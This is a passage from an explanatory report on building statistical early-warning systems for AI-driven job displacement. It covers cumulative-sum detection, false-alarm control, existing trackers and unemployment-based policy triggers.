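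So far the calculations concern a single test at the end of a fixed period. A warning system looks at new figures every month, and a gradual decline may never produce one month bad enough to stand out. The cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for monitoring factory output, deals with this by adding up small shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

- zₜ is how far this month's figure falls below its expected level, in standard deviations.
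- k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating, often 0.5.
- Sₜ is the running total, which starts at 0 and can't go below it.
- The alarm sounds when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h, often 4 or 5.

Suppose an analyst tracks the hiring of beginners in exposed jobs, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, and employers start cutting back in month 3:

| Month | Shortfall z | z − 0.5 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
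| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single month reaches 1.96, so testing each month separately would not have detected the cutback. The cumulative sum crosses its alarm threshold in the sixth month.

A lower threshold would have raised it sooner, at the price of more false alarms. These are the standard averages for k = 0.5 when monthly readings are independent and normally distributed:

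| Threshold h | Time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Months to detect a drop of 1 standard deviation | Months to detect a drop of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 10 years | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | about 28 years | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | about 78 years | 10 | 38 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms almost eight times rarer. It delays detection of a large drop by only four months, but it delays detection of a small drop by almost two years. Gradual displacement is more likely to look like a small drop, at least at first.

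Real job figures would give more false alarms than the table suggests, because weak months tend to cluster. Averaging makes this worse. Consecutive readings of a twelve-month average, like the one Atkinson and Yamco used for young entrants, share eleven months of data, so one bad month would be counted in the running total twelve times.

A system's false alarm rate is also hard to estimate from a short record. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, point out that the usual method ignores series in which no alarm has sounded yet. Suppose analysts watch three hiring series for ten years, during which no displacement occurs. One series gives a false alarm after four years and the other two give none. The usual method would count only the first series and estimate one false alarm every four years.

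One way to estimate the average time to a false alarm is to assume that a series without one would have its first after the data end. If three series each cover ten years and only one has a false alarm, after four years, then all three go four years without one and two thirds go the remaining six. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 4 + 6 × ⅔ = 8 years. Data on generative AI cover only about four years, so analysts would need older data to estimate false alarm rates.

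### Many indicators at once

A system that monitors many series will produce false alarms even if each test is sound. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Researchers who try 20 combinations of age group, exposure score and starting date face a similar problem, even if they publish only one result.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 indicators, the threshold for each is 0.25 percent, so an estimate must be about 3 standard errors from zero to be significant. This raises the minimum detectable effect for the ADP comparison from 10 to 14 points. If the effect grows by 5 points a year, detection takes about nine months longer.

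This correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as monthly updates do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that Stanford will update their key results every month. Each update contains nearly all the data of the one before, so twelve updates give far fewer than twelve independent chances of a false alarm.

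In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) dealt with the same problem in daily smartphone data from young people with unstable moods. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which nothing changed and recorded the most extreme result in each over a week or two of monitoring. To keep the chance of a false alarm in that period at 10 percent, they set a threshold that only 10 percent of the simulations crossed. This method kept the false alarm rate close to the target and detected more real changes than the Bonferroni correction.

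Labour economists could do the same with simulated years of job figures. Simulating a labour market without displacement would be the difficult part, because employment figures have seasonal patterns, slow trends and recessions, whereas Martin and colleagues drew each day's data independently. A simulation that left out hiring slumps would give a threshold that is too low.

### Revisions and breaks

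Revisions add noise that a standard error usually leaves out. Suppose a first estimate of hiring has a sampling error of 3 percent, and later corrections typically move it by another 2 percent. If the two are unrelated, the combined error is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 percent, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 8.4 to about 10 percent. Analysts need to test a warning rule on the figures as first published, because they will overrate it if they use corrected figures that nobody had at the time.

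Changes in method can matter more than corrections to the numbers. Analysts relying only on the ADP study's firm-adjusted estimate for the most exposed fifth of jobs would have issued a warning in August 2025. They would have had to withdraw it a year later, when new data and better occupation matching left the estimate statistically insignificant under the same firm-selection rules.

Structural-break tests check whether a series changed course. If analysts choose a date beforehand, such as November 2022, they can use a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after that date fit the data much better than a single trend. If they don't know the date, they can test every candidate and keep the one with the strongest evidence of a break, but testing many dates makes it more likely that random variation will look like a break. To compensate, the usual 5 percent threshold for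 a change in a single average rises from about 2 standard errors to about 2.9.

The search also needs data on both sides of a break, so it normally skips the first and last 15 percent of the series. With five years of monthly figures, it could not find a change in the latest nine months. Break tests are therefore better for dating a decline afterwards than for warning of one. Martin and colleagues note that when nothing has changed, a search of this kind tends to pick dates near the edges of the period it covers, so an apparent break in the most recent months it covers could easily be noise.

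### The Sahm rule

The best-known warning rule for the American labour market is much simpler than these tests. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for sending people money early in a recession. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous twelve months.

In July 2024, for example, the rates for the latest three months were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60, and the difference of 0.53 points triggered the rule.

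The Sahm rule has signalled every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months of the start. It worked well partly because unemployment figures change little after publication, so the rule is about as accurate on first estimates as on final ones, and partly because economists had many past recessions to use in choosing the threshold. But no recession followed its signal in 2024. Sahm had cautioned that immigration and other growth in the labour force could be pushing up unemployment without a fall in demand for workers.

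Nobody can yet choose a threshold for AI displacement in the same way, because there are no earlier episodes to test it on. The Sahm rule would be a poor substitute. It triggers only when the number of unemployed people rises by about 850,000 within roughly a year, while the 300,000 missing hires in the example would add at most 300,000, or 0.18 percentage points of the unemployment rate. The rule would also miss a slow, steady rise. The unemployment rate rose by an average of about 0.3 points a year between April 2023 and March 2026. A steady rise at that pace could continue for decades without triggering the rule, because the low point used for comparison would rise too.

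## From separate signals to a warning system

Several research groups now publish regular readings of the signals described so far, and governments are starting to do the same. None of them appears to have said in advance what reading would count as a warning of displacement.

### The trackers now running

| Tracker | What it follows | Updates | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard (Stanford and ADP) | Employment by age and AI exposure | Monthly | Young workers losing ground in exposed jobs |
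| Transformation Tracker (Stanford) | 12 national signs of explosive, AI-driven growth | First release in June 2026 | 7 show no evidence, 3 mild, 2 strong |
| Adoption Monitor (Stanford) | Surveys of AI use | First release in June 2026 | Use mostly rising |
| Budget Lab (Yale) | Mix of occupations; unemployment by exposure | Regularly | No clear link with AI |
| Anthropic | Unemployment and new job starts by observed exposure | Periodic updates planned | No clear rise in unemployment; fewer young people starting exposed jobs |

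The three Stanford trackers make up the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The Canaries Dashboard extends the ADP study of young workers, and the lab warns that it measures a correlation, not a causal effect.

A newer breakdown by sex shows why a warning system needs a comparison group. Since November 2022, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed fifth, a difference of 5.8 points. In the past year, it shrank by 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 3.6 percent in the least exposed, a difference of only 1.8 points. The part of the decline linked to exposure had therefore become smaller, but someone watching only the most exposed occupations would have concluded that AI was hurting young women more than before. For young men, the difference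 narrowed only from 5.2 to 4.2 points. The least exposed fifth of occupations holds 6.4 percent of the sample's workers, so the one-year figures may be noisy.

The dashboard includes only firms with five years of records, and the five-year window moves forward every month. Unless the lab changes its method, by the end of 2027 the window will no longer include November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release and the usual baseline. The lab also plans to expand and reweight the sample. Anyone using the dashboard for warnings should therefore save each release.

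The Transformation Tracker is less useful for detecting displacement. One of its two "strong" readings is for capital's share of income, which is rated strong because it keeps rising. But that share has been rising for a long time, so under the same rule it would probably have counted as strong evidence of an AI transformation before generative AI existed.

Anthropic's economists plan to repeat Massenkoff and McCrory's analysis as new data arrive. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* describes this as an early-warning system. Anthropic prioritizes unemployment because openings in a related role may offset a fall in job advertisements, and because most serious harm should include a period of joblessness. Its tracker is therefore a reasonable check for severe harm but a slow one for gradual displacement. In July, Revelio Labs (2026) launched its own tracker, which it describes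 as a real-time measure.

### Measuring change in the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab asks how fast the whole mix of jobs is changing. It uses a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The usual formula is half the sum of the absolute changes in occupations' shares of employment:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢₜ − sᵢ₀|

Here sᵢ₀ is occupation i's share of employment at the start and sᵢₜ is its share at a later date. Suppose an economy has three occupations:

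| Occupation | Share in 2022 | Share in 2026 | Absolute change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 40% | 34% | 6 |
| Software developers | 25% | 24% | 1 |
| Nurses | 35% | 42% | 7 |

The changes add up to 14 points. The formula halves this sum because it counts each shift twice, once as a gain for one occupation and once as a loss for another. The index is therefore 7 percent, which means 7 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the 2022 mix.

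The Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of jobs during the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with changes over similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, written by the study's researchers, reports that the mix had changed slightly faster this time, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady. The latest analysis, from October 14, 2026, again found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

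The comparison with the computer era is less reassuring than it sounds, because routine jobs were disappearing then. If AI is changing the mix of jobs at a similar pace, it could be displacing people just as gradually.

The index is also insensitive to small losses. In the earlier example, employers fail to hire 300,000 people in a group of 10 million workers. If all 300,000 found other work, the national index would rise by only about 0.18 points. The researchers acknowledge that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house.

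Sampling noise pushes the index up, because random errors in either direction count as change. With 500 equally common occupations and two independent samples of 50,000 workers, chance alone would produce a reading of about 5.6 percent. Averaging over many months reduces this noise, but fewer households now answer the Current Population Survey (CPS), which increases it. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some of the apparent speed-up since the computer era may not be real.

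Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, says in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) that major disruption would show up as massive changes in the job mix and in how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. Those are sensible tests for a crisis, but a warning system also has to detect displacement before it becomes one.

### Official efforts

In the United States, the closest thing to an official tool is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations by exposure. The list will age quickly because, according to BLS, its three theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and the agency's next employment projections are due in 2027.

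Congress has mostly proposed collecting better data. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026. Some of them require attributing layoffs to AI, and the paper questions whether anyone can do this reliably. Another of the six, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would make the Labor Department track workers' moves between jobs affected by AI, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). At a Senate hearing in July, the labour researcher Liya Palagashvili suggested linking companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay. Linking these data would be more useful for a warning system than asking employers why they dismissed people, because it would also cover jobs they never filled.

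In November 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the British government was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), cited an extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which will study employment and how AI's effects differ between generations and regions. The answer named no indicators or thresholds.

Denmark and Finland could probably build a good warning system, because they already have job records for their whole populations. So far, researchers there have used these records for individual studies of AI rather than regular warnings.

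### One index or several signals in sequence

A composite index combines several indicators into one number, which is easy to publish and to attach to a policy. Suppose analysts measure five indicators in standard deviations from normal and average them. If hiring of beginners is 2 standard deviations worse than normal and the other four indicators are normal, the composite is 0.4. The average of five independent indicators has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a composite of 0.4 is within normal variation and hides the drop in hiring.

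If all five indicators are 1 standard deviation worse, the composite is 1.0, or about 2.2 of its own standard deviations. It would give a warning that no single indicator could. But a moderate decline in all five indicators at once looks more like a recession than the start of gradual displacement. Indicators can also cancel each other out, since average pay may rise when employers stop hiring low-paid beginners.

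With a panel, analysts keep the indicators separate and read them in order. The expected sequence is that AI use rises, hiring of beginners falls, more people move into worse jobs, earnings weaken and finally unemployment rises. This suits gradual displacement better, but it leaves analysts more room to explain away a failed prediction. If hiring falls and nothing follows, they can say the next step hasn't happened yet. A deadline would prevent this. For example, they could commit to recording a false alarm if moves into worse jobs don't increase within two years.

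### Which steps have evidence

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI use rises | Strong |
| Hiring of beginners falls | Fairly strong for the fall; AI's share of the blame is disputed |
| Moves into worse jobs increase | Some for graduates, little for people changing jobs |
| Earnings weaken | Some for graduates; small and disputed for other workers |
| Unemployment rises | Conflicting |
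| Each step leads to the next | Conjecture |

A warning system can go wrong at the first step, measuring AI adoption. Axios noted that the share of businesses reporting current or expected AI use rose sharply because the Census Bureau changed how it asks about it. A system that didn't account for this change would have mistaken the rise for a surge in adoption.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The report attributes the gap to weak hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This fall is a better signal than the 1.5 million estimate,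 which depends on a trend that might have slowed anyway. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that compares college majors by their exposure to AI, is the most useful new source on moves into worse jobs and lower earnings. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their initial earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Worse jobs and lower earnings may appear together rather than one after the other, since a graduate who takes a job in a lower-paying sector earns less from the start.

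The evidence on unemployment conflicts. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes what appears to be an internal Goldman Sachs report that links AI exposure to unemployment in professional industries outside technology, such as finance. But the link could reflect the weak economy after the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, but they did find some sign that it was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

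Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. A test could check whether the occupations that took up AI first were also the first to hire fewer beginners, and whether their workers later moved into lower-level jobs and lost pay. If the order varied randomly between occupations, tracking the five indicators as a panel would have no advantage over tracking them separately.

### A rule that could be tested

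Analysts could fix a rule now and see how it performs. An illustrative version might be:

- **Jobs:** the occupations in the Bureau's very high exposure group as published in August 2026, compared with those in its low and moderate groups.
- **Workers:** people aged 22 to 25, compared with people aged 35 to 49 in the same jobs.
- **Threshold:** hiring of young people at least 15 percent below what the comparison predicts, for two quarters in a row.
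- **Sources:** agreement between at least two of the ADP payrolls, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) and the CPS.

The QWI doesn't record occupations, so the rule would also need a fixed list of industries that employ many people in the exposed jobs.

Requiring two of three sources to show a decline before issuing a warning works better than relying on one. Suppose each source has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real decline. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two give a false alarm is 0.7 percent, and the chance that at least two detect a real decline is 90 percent. Requiring all three would almost eliminate false alarms but detect only about half of real declines.

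The weak assumption is that the three sources are independent. A hiring slump affects all of them at once, and if they all use the same exposure scores, they share any errors in those scores. Agreement among the sources therefore protects against sampling noise much better than it protects against attributing to AI a change that has another cause.

A rule with a threshold of −0.10, applied to Meng and Chen's triple comparison, would have given false alarms about AI in the downturns after 2000 and 2007. It would rarely have done so in periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the 2008 recession.

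Analysts could add a condition that employment of older workers in exposed industries must be holding steady. That employment fell in both earlier downturns but not recently, so the new rule would have given no warning then and would give one today. This fit is suspect, because anyone proposing the condition now already knows the data it has to match. The condition could also prevent a warning in a recession, which Gimbel expects to be AI's next big test in the labour market because it could push companies to adopt the technology.

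A fair test would use each figure as first published and a list of exposed jobs that someone could have drawn up at the time. A test on the 1980s, for instance, couldn't use the measure of routine work that economists developed in 2003. Earlier episodes can show how often the rule gives false alarms and whether it would have detected a slow decline, but not how well it separates AI from other causes today.

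Whoever runs the system should also publish a record of its false warnings and the displacement it missed. This requires deciding beforehand how to judge a warning. For example, an independent group could review each warning three years later, using complete wage records and data on which firms had adopted AI.

### What should follow a warning

A weak warning can justify steps that would waste little if it turned out to be false. For example, statistical agencies could publish hiring figures for the affected jobs more often, or ask a sample of employers which posts they left empty and why.

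Targeted help needs stronger evidence because it depends on deciding whom AI has harmed. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* suggests building on trade adjustment assistance, the American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* draws the opposite lesson from the now-defunct programme because its strict eligibility rules kept people from getting benefits. Eligibility would probably be even harder to prove with AI, since workers could point to imports in their industry, but a graduate can't prove that AI eliminated a vacancy nobody advertised.

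Benefits that don't depend on the cause of unemployment avoid this problem. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours ordinary unemployment insurance because it already exists in every state and responds to any shock. Unemployment insurance works well for layoffs but poorly for reduced hiring, since most people looking for a first job can't claim it.

Unemployment insurance also shows how hard it is to set triggers. The United States has automatic rules that add 13 or 20 weeks of benefits when unemployment is high. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* explains that the thresholds are so strict that the rules rarely take effect, and Congress has had to pass temporary extensions in every recession for 40 years.

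In that paper, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) tested alternatives by simulating workers' job histories week by week in each state. Triggers designed to act at the start of a recession extended benefits in stronger labour markets than past extensions had. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, Congress's improvised extensions added about as many weeks as common proposals for automatic triggers would have, but directed more of them to places where jobs were scarce. The automatic proposals would have cost almost nothing extra. Their main advantage, Gruber told MIT News, is that people would no longer have to wait for a last-minute vote to learn whether their benefits would continue.

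### Proposals that use triggers

AI companies have proposed triggers of their own. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", but it doesn't define those thresholds.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a more specific framework with unemployment as the main trigger:

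| Unemployment | Examples of proposed policies |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more Americans, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes and ways to share AI's gains |

Unemployment is familiar and measured every month, but it is the last step in the sequence. At the November 2026 rate of 4.0 percent, about 10 million more people would have to become unemployed before the rate reached 10 percent, more than thirty times the 300,000 missing hires in the earlier example. Payments to people who can't find a first job start only when the rate reaches 10 percent, although current evidence suggests that these people are among the first affected.

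Anthropic partly recognises the problem. It also recommends watching pay, underemployment and labour force participation, and it places some measures in the lowest tier so that they start before disruption is visible. One of these is wage insurance, which suits gradual displacement because it tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Anthropic notes, however, that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging than those from the United States. Moving help for new entrants to the lowest tier, with a trigger based on hiring, would fix much of the remaining mismatch.

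### Objections

Companies may change what they report once money depends on it. Some companies now blame AI for ordinary layoffs to impress investors, but they would have a reason to report no AI layoffs if reporting them triggered a new tax. A trigger should therefore rely on records that employers already file for other purposes, such as wage reports, where false entries are easier to detect.

AI companies also supply some of the evidence. Usage data from Anthropic and Microsoft are two of the Bureau's five sources, and Stanford uses Anthropic's data to separate automation from assistance. The direction of any bias is unclear, because a company may want its product to look powerful to investors but harmless to legislators.

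A more basic limit is that the data show what people ask an AI model to do but not what their jobs are. If a café owner uses Claude for the accounts, the task counts towards bookkeepers' exposure. Analysts can check how much a warning depends on such data by running the warning rule with and without them. Anthropic says that one company's data are incomplete, and it supports reporting requirements for AI developers, including itself.

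Thresholds also attract political pressure. If an extra 13 weeks of benefits began at exactly 5 percent unemployment, a reading of 4.9 percent would save whoever had to pay for them a lot of money. States have already used their right to opt out of the less strict triggers for longer unemployment benefits. Increasing benefits in small steps, such as two more weeks for every 0.2 points, would give people less reason to fight over any single reading. Legislators could still change the formula, but they would have to do so publicly.
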